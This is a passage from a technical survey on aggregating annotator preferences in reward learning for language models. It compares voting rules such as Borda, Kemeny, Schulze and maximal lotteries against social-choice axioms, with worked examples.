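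Hollender and Kraiczy prove that more flexible reward functions, namely polynomials of any fixed degree, can still violate both unanimity and pairwise majority consistency. Their proof for degree k uses k(k + 1) + 2 responses, placed so that, when v′ and v coincide, only one polynomial of that degree achieves the lowest loss, and it decreases in both features. Moving v′ slightly away from v changes the best polynomial only slightly, so the reversal remains.

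They prove a similar result about unanimity for neural networks with one hidden layer, any fixed width of at least 2, and a suitable limit on the size of the parameters. Their construction for a network of width 10 uses 1,683 responses. In both proofs, the number of responses grows with the model's flexibility. A model flexible enough to assign any reward to each response in its dataset would satisfy unanimity on those responses, for the same reason as before. The theorems apply when the dataset has too many responses for the model to do this.

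### Balancing the comparisons

Hollender and Kraiczy also prove that better data can restore unanimity without changing the loss or the linear reward. They assume that the comparisons cover every direction in feature space equally often, that every feature difference has length 1, and that at least two annotators have different directions. The fitted reward then satisfies unanimity, even for pairs of responses that nobody compared. The theorem covers the Bradley–Terry loss and many other convex losses.

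The proof uses the symmetry of the data, which makes each annotator's contribution to the loss depend only on the length of θ and its angle to that annotator's weights. The contribution falls as the angle shrinks. Suppose every annotator prefers a change in some direction u, but θ assigns it a negative reward. Then we can tilt θ towards u, keeping its length the same, in a way that reduces its angle to every annotator's weights. This lowers every annotator's contribution to the loss, so θ was not optimal.

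Uniform directions alone are not enough, as Hollender and Kraiczy show with a counterexample in which the lengths of the feature differences vary slightly with direction, following an ellipse. A developer can easily equalise the lengths by dividing each feature difference by its length before computing the loss. This does not change linear annotators' preferences. In the six-response example, normalising alone is enough when ε is small. The weights become about (0.10, 0.97), and the fit returns the full majority ranking, with c′ above c.

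Uniform directions are much harder to achieve because a language model's answers do not spread evenly over hundreds of dimensions. The developer would have to reweight the comparisons or collect new ones, and Hollender and Kraiczy do not yet say how many comparisons would be enough.

Pairwise majority consistency can fail even with perfectly balanced data, though it may not be desirable here. If 51% of annotators have one weight vector and 49% have another, the axiom requires the reward to follow the larger group on every pair, and to switch completely if the shares reverse. A compromise between the two groups may be better.

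### Majority labels repair only one axiom

Ge and colleagues next consider a loss that uses only the majority's preference on each pair. When the majority ranking is feasible, some θ produces it without ties. Scaling up this θ without bound pushes the loss on every pair towards its lowest possible value. Any other ranking gets at least one pair wrong and has a loss of at least ℓ(0) on that pair, so the rule must return the majority ranking.

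Ge and colleagues prove that unanimity can still fail under every linear rule that uses only the direction of each majority. Their example has nine responses and four features. Eight of the responses each have a single nonzero feature, equal to 1 or −1. The ninth, c*, has the value 1/5 on all four features. A majority prefers c* to every other response, but no linear reward can rank it first. Its reward is a fifth of the sum of the four weights, which is at most four fifths of the largest absolute weight, and one of the other eight responses has a reward equal to that largest absolute weight.

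The rule therefore has to rank some response above c*. The majority verdicts do not show whether two of the five annotators prefer that response to c* or none do. Whichever response the rule chooses, Ge and colleagues construct a profile with the same majorities in which all five annotators prefer c* to it. This problem does not arise with free rewards, because fitting to majority labels can put c* first.

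### Leximax Copeland subject to unanimity

Their solution is to build the ranking from the top down and keep it feasible at every step. The rule, leximax Copeland subject to Pareto optimality, works as follows:

1. List all pairs on which the annotators are unanimous, and compute every response's Copeland score, its number of majority wins.
2. Take the response with the highest score and check whether some θ ranks it first while ordering every unanimous pair correctly. If not, try the response with the next highest score, and so on.
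3. Fix the first response that passes in first place. Fill second place in the same way, keeping first place fixed, and continue until every place is filled.

Each check solves a linear program to find a θ with r(y) ≥ r(z) + 1 for every pair whose order is already required. With m responses, the rule needs at most about m²/2 checks, or 5,000 for 100 responses.

Ge and colleagues prove that the rule satisfies unanimity, pairwise majority consistency, majority consistency, and winner monotonicity, which is monotonicity for the top-ranked response only. It does not satisfy separability for rankings, which requires that merging two groups with the same collective ranking leaves that ranking unchanged. Kemeny's rule picks the ranking with the fewest disagreements. When restricted to feasible rankings, it still satisfies separability but no longer satisfies unanimity, and imposing unanimity on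 it makes it lose separability.

The guarantees assume that every annotator's ranking is feasible, so at least one feasible ranking respects all the unanimous pairs. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* points out that if no feasible ranking does, the rule cannot fill even the first place. The rule needs only the majority preferences and the unanimous pairs, not complete rankings, but a sample of labels may not reliably show which pairs are unanimous. If 90% of annotators prefer y to z, ten randomly chosen annotators will all choose y about 35% of the time.

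The guarantees also cover only the responses in the dataset. In the six-response example with δ = 2, the weights (1, 0.6) give the same ranking as the rule. But suppose a new response differs from an existing one by (−1, 1.2). Group 1 values the change at 0.2 and group 2 at 1, so everyone prefers the new response, yet its reward is lower by 0.28. To satisfy unanimity on every possible pair, θ must be a sum of the annotators' weight vectors with nonnegative multipliers. Averaging those vectors would work if a developer collected enough labels from each annotator to estimate them.

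Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, simulated the six-response example with ε = 0.01, δ = 2 and the same 60–40 split. Each setting used noisy labels for between 5 and 2,000 comparisons per pair and was repeated with 30 random seeds. The Bradley–Terry fit violated unanimity and pairwise majority consistency more often as the data increased, and with 2,000 comparisons per pair it violated both on every seed. Leximax Copeland never violated unanimity, which it enforces directly, and it satisfied pairwise majority consistency on every seed with 100 or more comparisons per pair.

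However, both methods usually ranked a first, even though group 2 values it at −2, the lowest value in the example. The simulation confirms that more labels do not fix the failure, but satisfying the axioms did not help group 2. Because Rawat used the example from the proof, the simulation also does not show how often the failure happens with real responses.

### How far real preferences are from linear

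*Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* drops the assumption that annotators' rankings are feasible. It adds a separate correction s(y), called slack, to each response's reward:

r(y) = θ·φ(y) + s(y).

A linear program then minimises Σ|s(y)| while requiring the reward to order every unanimous pair and every majority pair correctly, by a margin of at least η. Each weight must lie between −1 and 1. If the majorities form cycles, the program first drops enough majority pairs to break them, but keeps every unanimous pair.

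In the example of three responses with feature values 0, 1 and 2, suppose all annotators rank the middle response first, then the one at 2, then the one at 0. No linear reward gives this ranking. The smallest total slack is 1.5η, reached by setting the weight θ to η/2 and putting all the slack on the middle response. For m responses, the smallest total is at most η⌊m²/4⌋, because it is always possible to set θ to zero and space the rewards η apart around zero. Some profiles require at least half of this bound. The total is informative only relative to the margin η, since a smaller η makes the bound as small as we like.

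New responses have no s(y), so slack cannot help with them. The paper therefore proposes a second program that also penalises pairs the linear part θ·φ(y) fails to order correctly by the margin, and deploys only the linear part. The paper tests this program on data from the Habermas Machine project, in which five people rank four model-written statements, the same format as the profiles Delemazure analysed. It samples 500 questions at a time and represents each statement by a fixed embedding with 768 features.

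| Method | Unanimous pairs reversed | Other majority pairs reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Linear Bradley–Terry | 2.24% | 22.71% |
| Linear part of the second program | 0.44% | 1.72% |

This is better evidence than the simulation that the failure occurs outside constructed examples. A fit with free rewards would reverse none of the unanimous pairs. The rate is low, though, and "unanimous" here means that five people agreed. The percentages also come from the statements used for fitting, and the second program directly targets the errors that the table counts. With 768 weights and 500 questions, some of that program's advantage may come from memorising the data.

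### Richer features and majority cycles

Unanimity fails when the model has too few features to represent what annotators agree on. If R and G in the running example had identical features, the model would have to give them the same reward, although all five annotators prefer R to G. Adding features therefore seems an obvious remedy.

Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, argue that richer features also have a drawback. They compare a reward model's loss with the loss from predicting every share P(y ≻ z) exactly, and split the difference into embedding loss and agreement cost. Embedding loss comes from giving the same features to responses that annotators treat differently. Agreement cost comes from the remaining preferences that no single reward can reproduce, such as majority cycles.

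Their example has three responses in a cycle, each beating the next with a share of 2/3. If the features distinguish all three, the embedding loss is zero, but the best reward is equal for all three and predicts 1/2 for every pair, so the agreement cost is about 0.057 per pair. If the features merge two of the responses, the average share between the merged pair and the third response is 1/2, which an equal reward fits perfectly. The agreement cost is then zero, and the embedding loss is 0.057 per pair.

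The total is the same in both cases, which raises a doubt about one of their conclusions. In experiments with synthetic data and with ratings of jokes, sushi and chatbot answers, they report that the total loss was often lowest with an intermediate number of features, and they attribute this to the tradeoff. But if the richer features include the simpler ones, the model can reproduce any reward based on the simpler features, so an exact fit to the same data can't get worse. A higher total with richer features must therefore come from something else, such as limits on the reward or imperfect optimisation. The split does establish that richer features expose the reward model to more disagreements, including cycles it cannot represent.

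### When the model learns its features

Developers usually train the whole reward model, so its features change along with the final weights. Part of the linear analysis still applies if the last layer is linear, because the loss is then convex in that layer's weights. Once training without a penalty has converged, those weights are the best linear fit to the features that the earlier layers have learned, so they satisfy the equation with one condition per feature.

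If the features are trained too, training can separate responses whose features were too similar. In the six-response example, the fit predicts a share of about 1/2 for c′ over c, but the true share is 1. This is by far the largest error on any pair. With fixed features, it has little influence because the feature difference is so small. With trainable features, the same error moves the features of c′ towards a higher reward and those of c towards a lower one. A large network may well remove the reversal on its training data.

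New responses get no such correction. To rank two medical answers that differ only in the dose, for example, the model must have learned from other comparisons to represent that difference and give it the right sign. Hollender and Kraiczy conjecture that their negative results extend to deeper networks, and to transformers of a fixed size, when these take a frozen embedding as input. The conjecture does not cover models that train the embedding itself. Dong and colleagues study training that updates the features and the reward together, and find no guarantee that either part of their loss will shrink. In their setting, each round also makes high-reward responses more common, so training can settle only when all the remaining responses have equal rewards, a result that depends on having no KL penalty.

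## Other voting rules that produce a ranking

Borda's rule can override a majority and be affected by clones, even when each response's reward can be set independently. Regularisation fixes neither problem, so a developer who objects to them has to use a different rule. Seven well-known alternatives also produce a ranking, but they use the annotators' preferences in very different ways.

### Eight rules, eight rankings

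The following profile of 15 annotators comes from Berker and colleagues, with the responses renamed.

| Ranking, best first | Annotators |
|---|---|
| X, X′, Y, Z | 6 |
| Z, X′, X, Y | 5 |
| Y, Z, X, X′ | 2 |
| Y, Z, X′, X | 2 |

Everyone ranks X and X′ next to each other, so they are clones. The majorities are as follows.

| Majority | Votes | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| X over Y | 11–4 | 7 |
| X′ over Y | 11–4 | 7 |
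| Y over Z | 10–5 | 5 |
| Z over X | 9–6 | 3 |
| Z over X′ | 9–6 | 3 |
| X over X′ | 8–7 | 1 |

X beats Y, Y beats Z and Z beats X, so there is a cycle and no Condorcet winner. The seven rules work like this:

- Plurality ranks responses by first places. X has 6, Z has 5, Y has 4 and X′ has none.
- Instant runoff repeatedly removes the response with the fewest first places and counts its supporters for their next choice. X′ goes first, then Y. All four of Y's supporters have Z next, so Z beats X by 9 to 6. The ranking is the order of removal in reverse.
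- Copeland's rule counts majority wins, with half a win for a tie. X and Z have two wins each, and X′ and Y have one each.
- Kemeny's rule picks the ranking with the fewest disagreements. Each annotator who orders a pair the other way adds one. The ranking Z, X, X′, Y has 6 + 6 + 10 + 7 + 4 + 4 = 37, while X, X′, Y, Z has 38.
- Minimax ranks responses by their worst defeat, smallest first. X and X′ each lose to Z by 3, Z loses to Y by 5, and Y loses to X by 7.
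- Ranked pairs goes through the majorities from the largest margin to the smallest and accepts each one unless it would complete a cycle. It accepts the first three in the table, rejects both of Z's wins, and accepts X over X′.
- Schulze's method compares chains of majorities. A chain is as strong as its smallest margin, and y ranks above z if the strongest chain from y to z is stronger than the strongest one back. The chain from X through Y to Z has strength 5, and Z's direct win over X has strength 3, so X ranks above Z. The strongest chains between X and X′ have strength 3 in both directions, so they tie.

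| Rule | Result |
|---|---|
| Plurality | X, Z, Y, X′ |
| Instant runoff | Z, X, Y, X′ |
| Borda (25, 24, 23, 18 points) | X, X′, Z, Y |
| Copeland | X and Z tie, then X′ and Y tie |
| Kemeny | Z, X, X′, Y |
| Minimax | X and X′ tie, then Z, Y |
| Ranked pairs | X, X′, Y, Z |
| Schulze | X and X′ tie, then Y, Z |

No two rules give the same result, although all eight start from the same 15 rankings.

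### Which axioms they satisfy

*Split Cycle* (Holliday and Pacuit, 2020) collects proofs and counterexamples for many of the entries in the table below. The columns for monotonicity, Condorcet consistency and clones concern the winner. Reinforcement has two columns, one for merging groups that share a winner and one for merging groups that share a whole ranking.

| Rule | Unanimity | Monotonicity | Condorcet consistency | Arrow's IIA | Independence of clones | Reinforcement (winner) | Reinforcement (ranking) |
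|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borda | yes | yes | no | no | no | yes | yes |
| Plurality | ties possible | yes | no | no | no | yes | yes |
| Instant runoff | ties possible | no | no | no | yes | no | yes |
| Copeland | yes | yes | yes | no | no | no | no |
| Kemeny | yes | yes | yes | no | no | no | yes |
| Minimax | ties possible | yes | yes | no | no | no | no |
| Ranked pairs | yes | yes | yes | no | yes, with a suitable tie-break | no | no |
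| Schulze | yes | yes | yes | no | yes | no | no |

"Ties possible" means that the rule can rank y and z equally even when everyone prefers y to z. Plurality does this whenever nobody ranks either of them first.

Arrow's theorem leads us to expect that all eight rules in the table fail IIA, and one example shows that they do. Suppose three annotators rank the responses A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. By symmetry, no rule in the table can put A above B. Now let the second annotator switch to B, A, C and the third to A, B, C. No annotator has changed their order of A and B, but all eight rules now put A first.

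Kemeny's rule satisfies the ranking version of reinforcement because disagreements add up across groups, so a ranking with the fewest in each group also has the fewest in total. Instant runoff satisfies it too, because a response with the fewest first places in both groups has the fewest in the merged group. But instant runoff fails the winner version, because two groups can choose the same winner after removing the other responses in different orders.

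Schulze's method can fail badly when a developer merges two pools of annotators. In the example below, a negative number means that the majority goes the other way. (A theorem of Debord guarantees that profiles with these margins exist.)

| Margin | Group 1 | Group 2 | Merged |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 9 | 9 | 18 |
| B over C | 9 | 9 | 18 |
| C over A | 7 | −1 | 6 |
| A over D | 7 | −5 | 2 |
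| C over D | −5 | 9 | 4 |
| D over B | 5 | 5 | 10 |

Both groups rank the responses A, B, C, D. The other responses' chains to D have strength 7 in group 1, where they go through A's win over D, and strength 9 in group 2, where they go through C's win over D. D's chains to them have strength 5 in both groups. When the groups merge, opposing votes shrink both wins over D, and no chain to D is stronger than 4. D's chains to the others have strengths of 6 or more, so D moves from last place to first.

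### Why clones change some results

If we remove X′ from the profile of 15 annotators, Copeland's rule gives X, Y and Z one win each. Adding X′ back gives X and Z a second win each but leaves Y with one, so Y drops out of the tie.

Kemeny's rule changes its winner from X to Z when X′ joins. With three responses, the rule breaks the cycle by overruling Z's win over X, which has the smallest margin, 3. With the clone present, it would also have to overrule Z's win over X′, for a total of 6. Overruling Y's win over Z gives a total of only 5, so Z comes first. Copeland's and Kemeny's rules both add up results over pairs, and a clone adds more pairs.

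Ranked pairs and Schulze's method compare margins without adding them. A lemma in Holliday and Pacuit's paper shows why this helps when some responses are clones. If a cycle of majorities passes through some clones and at least one outside response, replacing every clone in it with one chosen clone and deleting repetitions gives a new cycle. Clones have the same margins against outside responses, so every margin in the new cycle already occurred in the old one, and its weakest link is at least as strong. Extra clones therefore can't create a stronger connection between outside responses. Holliday and Pacuit use the lemma for their own rule, Split Cycle, but the same reasoning applies to chains in Schulze's method.

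Minimax does not add margins either, but clones can still change its winner because it counts their defeats by each other. Suppose nine annotators rank B and three clones of A. Five prefer every clone to B, and four prefer B to every clone. Among the clones, A1 beats A2, A2 beats A3 and A3 beats A1, each by 6 to 3. Each clone's worst defeat is by a margin of 3, while B's is by a margin of 1, so B wins despite losing to every clone. With only one A, A would win. B also wins if every annotator reverses their ranking, so minimax picks the same response as both best and worst.

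*The Schulze Method of Voting* (Schulze, 2018) presents the method as a slight modification of minimax that avoids these failures, and cites simulations in which the two agreed almost 99% of the time. More than 200 organisations now use the Schulze method.

Thomas Zavist and Tideman showed in 1989 that when margins tie, clones can change the result of ranked pairs if the rule accepts every possible way of breaking the ties. They fixed this by using one voter's ranking to break ties, but this gives that voter more influence than the others. Berker and colleagues discuss a version that lets each voter break the ties in turn and accepts every resulting winner. It treats voters alike and remains independent of clones. Neither fix works with pooled comparison labels, which contain no individual's full ranking. Ties are also common in such data. For example, all the margins are equal if every pair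 has one label.

*Obvious Independence of Clones* (2022) sets a stricter standard than independence of clones. Instant runoff and ranked pairs meet it because both work in rounds, but the paper proves that Schulze's method does not. This may matter for persuading candidates that they need not withdraw, but it does not affect a fitted reward.

### What the rules need from comparison data

Pooled comparison labels are enough for every rule here except plurality and instant runoff, which the table below leaves out.

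| Rule | Input | Output | Cost for m responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borda | pairwise shares | scores | about m² steps |
| Copeland | majority directions | numbers of wins | about m² steps |
| Minimax | margins | sizes of worst defeats | about m² steps |
| Schulze | margins | order | about m³ steps |
| Ranked pairs | margins | order | polynomial with a fixed tie-break |
| Kemeny | pairwise shares | order | NP-hard |

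NP-hard means that no known algorithm solves every case in a time that grows only polynomially with m, the number of responses. Ten responses have 3.6 million rankings. Finding every possible winner of ranked pairs under all tie-breaks is NP-hard too. Schulze's method takes only about a million steps for 100 responses, so collecting enough labels is a bigger obstacle than the calculation.

Policy training needs numerical rewards, but a ranking doesn't determine them. Suppose the base policy is uniform over four responses and the KL penalty has weight β = 1. Rewards of 3, 2, 1 and 0 give the top response a probability of 64%, while rewards of 3, 2.9, 2.8 and 0 have the same order but give it 36%. A developer could treat the collective ranking as one annotator's ranking and fit the usual reward with a small L2 penalty. This would preserve the order, but the gaps between rewards would depend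 on the penalty rather than on how strongly the population was divided. Copeland's rule gives numerical scores, but it often produces ties. In Holliday and Pacuit's simulations with ten candidates and very many voters, it selected 1.31 winners on average.

Missing comparisons affect the rules differently. If 90% of annotators prefer A to B, 60% prefer B to C and nobody compares A with C, then Copeland, Kemeny, ranked pairs and Schulze all rank the responses A, B, C. Minimax ranks C above B, because C's only defeat is narrower than B's. It would also give first place to a response nobody had compared with anything, since it would have no defeats.

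Lanctot, Larson and colleagues (2024), in *Soft Condorcet Optimization for Ranking of General Agents*, tested several rules on incomplete data from simulated tournaments. Each tournament had 20 players with known skill levels, and each contest ranked four of them. Borda was among the least accurate methods, especially when players mostly met opponents of similar skill. Ranked pairs did much better in that case. But the simulated results were noisy observations of one true order, so the test shows how well the rules recover that order, not how fairly they combine different values.

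Small errors in the shares are a particular problem for rules that depend on majority directions. If 52% of the population prefers y to z, a sample of 100 labels has a majority for z about 31% of the time and a tie another 7%. Getting the direction right 95% of the time takes about 1,700 labels on that pair.

Borda's rule is more stable because it averages over opponents. With 100 responses and one independent label on every pair, a Borda score has a standard error of at most about 0.05, while each majority direction depends on one person's opinion. No single pair has much influence on Borda's rule, though responses with almost equal scores can still swap places.

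Kemeny's rule uses the size of each majority, but its result can still change abruptly. In the profile of 15, suppose one annotator switches from Y, Z, X, X′ to Y, X, Z, X′. Kemeny's winner changes from Z to X, and Z drops to last, because the ranking X, X′, Y, Z now has 37 disagreements and the old ranking has 38. Under Borda's rule, X gains a point and Z loses one, but the order stays the same.

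### Building the rules into a loss

Let t be the reward of the preferred response minus the reward of the rejected one. Lanctot and colleagues replace the standard loss on a label, log(1 + e^(−t)), with

σ(−t/τ) = 1/(1 + e^(t/τ)),

where τ controls the smoothness. This loss is close to 0 for a label that the rewards clearly agree with and close to 1 for one they clearly contradict. As τ shrinks, the total approaches the number of disagreements, which is what Kemeny's rule minimises.

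The loss also favours a Condorcet winner c before τ reaches zero. For each opponent z, the terms involving c add up to a constant plus

(margin of c over z) × σ((r(z) − r(c))/τ).

Every margin is positive, so raising r(c) always lowers the loss. If the developer limits rewards to a fixed range, the best solution gives c the highest allowed reward. Without this limit, the loss can keep falling as the rewards move apart.

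Lanctot and colleagues tried this on the same preferences as the running example, in which two annotators rank R, G, B and three rank B, R, G. Elo, a game rating system based on the Bradley–Terry model, put R first. The new loss produced the Kemeny order B, R, G.

The loss is not convex, so gradient descent may miss the best solution. It still worked well on rankings from PrefLib, an archive of data from elections, sports and other sources. With up to ten alternatives, its rankings disagreed with the exact Kemeny ranking on at most 4.3% of pairs on average. When a Condorcet winner existed, gradient descent ranked it first in at least 92% of cases in every size group up to 500 alternatives, but in only 56% of cases with more than 500.

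Lanctot and colleagues also predicted the results of Diplomacy, a board game for seven players, using 31,049 games between 52,958 people. The new loss ordered an average of 8.10 of the 21 pairs of players in a held-out game wrongly, compared with 8.34 for both Elo and Copeland. Ranked pairs was too slow to run on so many players. A convex loss did slightly better, at 8.05, even though it puts R first in the running example, so better prediction is not evidence for following the majority.

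*Differential Voting* proposes the same smooth version of Kemeny's rule for RLHF and adds a "soft Copeland" loss:

−tanh[b(σ(t/τ) − 1/2)] + (λ/2)t²,

where b controls how quickly the first term levels off and λ is the weight of a penalty on reward gaps. The paper proves that, for a single pair, the fitted gap has the same sign as the majority. The standard loss has this property too, so the proof does not establish that the loss follows Copeland's rule when there are many responses.

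The loss does not give Copeland's order. Averaged over the labels on a pair, its first term is multiplied by the majority margin, whereas Copeland's rule ignores the size of a majority. If λ is very small, the rewards move far apart and the tanh term has almost the same size for every pair. Minimising the loss then means choosing the ranking that overrules the smallest total of margins, which is Kemeny's rule. On the profile of 15, this puts Z first, although Copeland's rule ties X and Z. If λ is very large, the gaps between rewards stay small and the tanh term is nearly linear. The rewards then become proportional to each response's total margin, which gives the Borda order. To get Copeland's order, a developer can fit the standard loss to majority labels.

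The experiments in *Differential Voting* used synthetic preferences over five, seven or nine alternatives, with a separate reward for each alternative. The standard loss often failed to rank the Condorcet winner first, while the soft Kemeny loss always ranked it first in the test with mixed groups of annotators. The soft Copeland loss also ranked the Copeland winner first when there was a stable majority structure. These results are consistent with the analysis above, since Copeland and Kemeny both choose a Condorcet winner when one exists. None of the experiments trained a language model or used human labels.

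The paper's table of axioms also wrongly lists Kemeny's rule as satisfying Condorcet consistency but failing majority consistency. This is impossible with free rewards because Condorcet consistency implies majority consistency.

In real comparison data, some pairs have more labels than others, and these losses give those pairs more weight because they add up labels. The Kemeny loss still returns the majority ranking in the limit, whatever the weights, if the majorities form one. But if they form a cycle, the developer's choice of which pairs to label can decide where the cycle breaks.

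*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, a 2026 survey by two of the same researchers, describes another approach, in which a neural network learns a voting rule from examples. Early networks often behaved like Borda's rule even when trained on examples from other rules. Later networks imitated complex rules more accurately, but the survey reports that a network can predict a rule's winners well and still violate the axioms that rule satisfies on unfamiliar profiles. Penalizing violations helped, and sometimes produced rules unlike any classical rule. Certifying that a learned rule satisfies an axiom on every profile remains an open problem.

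A new loss also doesn't remove the problems caused by shared parameters. Kemeny's rule can violate unanimity when the reward must be linear. Hollender and Kraiczy's negative results for convex losses don't cover the smooth Kemeny loss, which isn't convex.

### Choosing a replacement for Borda

Condorcet-consistent rules work best on prompts where one response beats all the others. They choose that response however large the opposing minority is. Adding or removing losing responses can change the order of the lower places but never the winner, whereas under Borda's rule it can change the winner too. In the running example, B wins with or without G. How much a developer gains from these rules depends on how often the sampled responses have a Condorcet winner.

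Copeland is the easiest of these rules to adopt, since it only requires several labels per pair and a majority vote before fitting. It doesn't protect against clones when there is a cycle, and it treats a 51% majority the same as a 99% majority. Kemeny takes the size of the majority into account and handles merged groups better, but it is also vulnerable to clones and is hard to compute exactly. Minimax is a poor choice for sampled text because when near-copies beat one another in a cycle, a response that loses to all of them can win.

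Ranked pairs and Schulze fix the most problems with Borda's rule, because they follow majorities and resist exact clones. A third response that isn't an exact clone can still spoil the result. Holliday and Pacuit give examples in which a response wins under one of these rules, but neither it nor a new response wins once the new response, which loses to it, is added. Under both rules, adding annotators who rank a response last can also make that response win, which can't happen under Borda's rule. Instant runoff has the same fault, is not monotonic, and can eliminate a Condorcet winner early.

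Ranked pairs or Schulze could reasonably replace Borda when the list of responses is short and every pair has hundreds of labels, unless many pairwise contests are close. With one label per pair, neither rule can work as intended, because the margins don't show how the population is divided.

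## Maximal lotteries and Nash learning

Three annotators might rank three responses A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. Whichever response wins, two of the three annotators prefer the same alternative to it, and a rule that treats all annotators equally and all responses equally has to declare a tie. A language model still has to give an answer, but it can treat the responses equally by giving each one a third of the time. Maximal lotteries extend this idea to asymmetric cycles, and Nash learning from human feedback trains a policy towards the same probabilities.

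### How common cycles are

Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, prove that if no pair is tied, some reward function agrees with every pairwise majority exactly when the majorities contain no cycle. They then calculate how likely a cycle is when a panel of annotators ranks m responses, under two assumptions about where the rankings come from:

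- Impartial culture: each annotator independently draws a ranking, and all rankings are equally likely.
- The Luce model: each response has a positive weight. An annotator fills the ranking from the top, each time picking one of the remaining responses with probability proportional to its weight. The weights stay between two fixed positive limits however large m is.

In both cases, a panel of three or more produces a cycle with probability at least 1 − c₁e^(−c₂m), where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants independent of m.

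A calculation for three annotators under impartial culture shows why the probability of a cycle rises so fast. Any three responses form a cycle in 12 of the 216 combinations of rankings, or 1 in 18. If we divide 99 responses into 33 separate triples, the triples are independent, so the chance that none forms a cycle is (17/18)³³, or about 15%. A panel that ranks 100 responses therefore produces a cycle roughly 85% of the time or more.

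A cycle among poor responses does no harm if another response beats them all, so it matters more whether there is a Condorcet winner. Liu and colleagues prove that the probability that one exists also tends to zero, though more slowly. Ignoring logarithmic factors, it falls like m^(−1/2) with three annotators and m^(−2/3) with five. This happens in the Luce model even if one response has a larger weight than the others.

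However, neither assumption implies a cycle in the population the annotators come from. Under impartial culture, that population is evenly split on every pair. In the Luce model, its preference shares fit a Bradley–Terry model exactly. The cycles appear because a small panel gets some of the many majorities wrong, and if the Luce weights differ, the cycles disappear as the panel grows for a fixed list of responses. The theorem is therefore a good reason to distrust a few annotators' majorities over many responses, but it doesn't show that the values of a large population are cyclic.

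### A game between two lotteries

Let M(y, z) = P(y ≻ z) − P(z ≻ y) be the majority margin as a share. In the running example, two annotators rank R, G, B and three rank B, R, G, which gives this margin matrix.

| Margin of row over column | R | G | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| R | 0 | 1 | −0.2 |
| G | −1 | 0 | −0.2 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |

Now imagine a game in which two players each choose a lottery, meaning a probability distribution over the responses. Each draws a response from their lottery, and the first player receives from the second the margin of the first response over the second. A lottery p is maximal if it never loses on average, whatever the opponent does:

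Σ p(y)M(y, z) ≥ 0 for every response z, with the sum running over y.

Checking a lottery against single responses is enough, because its result against another lottery is an average of its results against that lottery's responses. The game is zero-sum and has the same rules for both players, so John von Neumann's minimax theorem guarantees that a maximal lottery exists. If both players use maximal lotteries, neither gains by switching, so the pair is a Nash equilibrium. According to Halpern and colleagues, the maximal lottery is unique except when the margins contain certain ties.

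*Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (2015) traces maximal lotteries to Germain Kreweras in 1965 and to Peter Fishburn, who proposed them independently in 1984. Economists and others have since rediscovered them. Linear programming can find a maximal lottery efficiently.

In the running example, the maximal lottery gives B probability one. The bottom row of the matrix has no negative entry, and any lottery that gives R or G positive probability loses to B on average.

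For a cycle with unequal margins, take the profile of 23 annotators from the start, where A beats B by 1 vote, B beats C by 3 and C beats A by 7. No single response is safe, so the lottery has to mix all three in such a way that each opponent breaks even. Against C, it gains 3 votes whenever it plays B and loses 7 whenever it plays A, so 3p(B) = 7p(A). Against A, it gains 7 with C and loses 1 with B, so 7p(C) = p(B). The solution is

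p(A) = 3/11, p(B) = 7/11, p(C) = 1/11.

In any cycle of three responses, each one's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two. In this profile, C has the highest Borda score but the lowest probability in the lottery.

### What the lottery guarantees

Maximal lotteries are Condorcet-consistent, which for a randomised rule means that a Condorcet winner gets probability one. Liu and colleagues also show that if there are no ties and no Condorcet winner, the lottery gives positive probability to at least three responses.

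Maximal lotteries are also invariant to exact clones. Suppose each response outside a set has the same margin against every member of the set. Then adding or removing members doesn't change the probability of any outside response, provided at least one member remains and the outside probabilities were unique to begin with. A maximal lottery can be built by treating the set as one response, finding a maximal lottery, and dividing the set's probability among its members by a maximal lottery for the contest between them. Responses outside the set face the same margins as before, and a response inside it can't gain from the internal contest, so the combined lottery is maximal.

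In the profile of 15 annotators used to compare ranking rules, the maximal lottery without the clone X′ gives X a probability of 1/3, Y 1/5 and Z 7/15. Adding X′ leaves these probabilities unchanged, because X beats X′ by 8 to 7 and so keeps its full 1/3 instead of sharing it with X′. Adding the same clone changed the winner under Kemeny's rule and removed Y from a tie under Copeland's.

Maximal lotteries also satisfy population consistency, the version of reinforcement for randomised rules. Merging two groups makes each margin a weighted average of their margins, so a lottery that is unbeaten in both groups is also unbeaten in the merged group.

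Maximal lotteries avoid the conflict between Condorcet consistency and reinforcement in the nine-voter proof because population consistency is a weaker condition than reinforcement. In that proof, a rule that names winners and treats responses alike has to name B in both groups. The maximal lottery instead gives each response probability one third in the first group and gives B probability one in the second. Because these lotteries differ, population consistency requires nothing of the merged group, where B's probability falls to zero.

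Unlike Borda's rule, maximal lotteries are not monotonic, as *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* notes. In the profile of 23 annotators, suppose one of the two who rank C, B, A moves A above B. A now beats B by 3 votes instead of 1, but its probability falls from 3/11 to 3/13. The extra support for A weakens B, which makes C safer to play, and C beats A.

### How the lottery escapes Arrow's theorem

Brandl and Brandt (2017), in *Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences*, prove that Arrow's conditions single out maximal lotteries once annotators compare lotteries instead of single responses. They assume that each annotator's preferences over lotteries satisfy three conditions:

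- Continuity: a small enough change to either lottery does not undo a strict preference between them.
- Convexity: if two lotteries are both better than a third, so is every mixture of the two. The same holds for "worse", "at least as good" and "at most as good".
- Symmetry: if q is as good as an even mixture of p and r, and the mixture λp + (1 − λ)r is as good as an even mixture of p and q, then λr + (1 − λ)p is as good as an even mixture of r and q.

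Symmetry is the least intuitive of the three conditions. Together, they mean that a function φ(p, q), linear in each lottery, describes the annotator's preferences. It is positive when the annotator prefers p to q, and φ(q, p) = −φ(p, q).

An aggregation rule turns these individual preferences into a collective preference of the same kind. Brandl and Brandt require it to satisfy

- anonymity, meaning that exchanging annotators changes nothing,
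- Pareto optimality, meaning that if everyone finds p at least as good as q, so does the collective, and strictly so if anyone strictly prefers p, and
- IIA, meaning that collective preferences over lotteries on a set of responses depend only on individual preferences over lotteries on that set.

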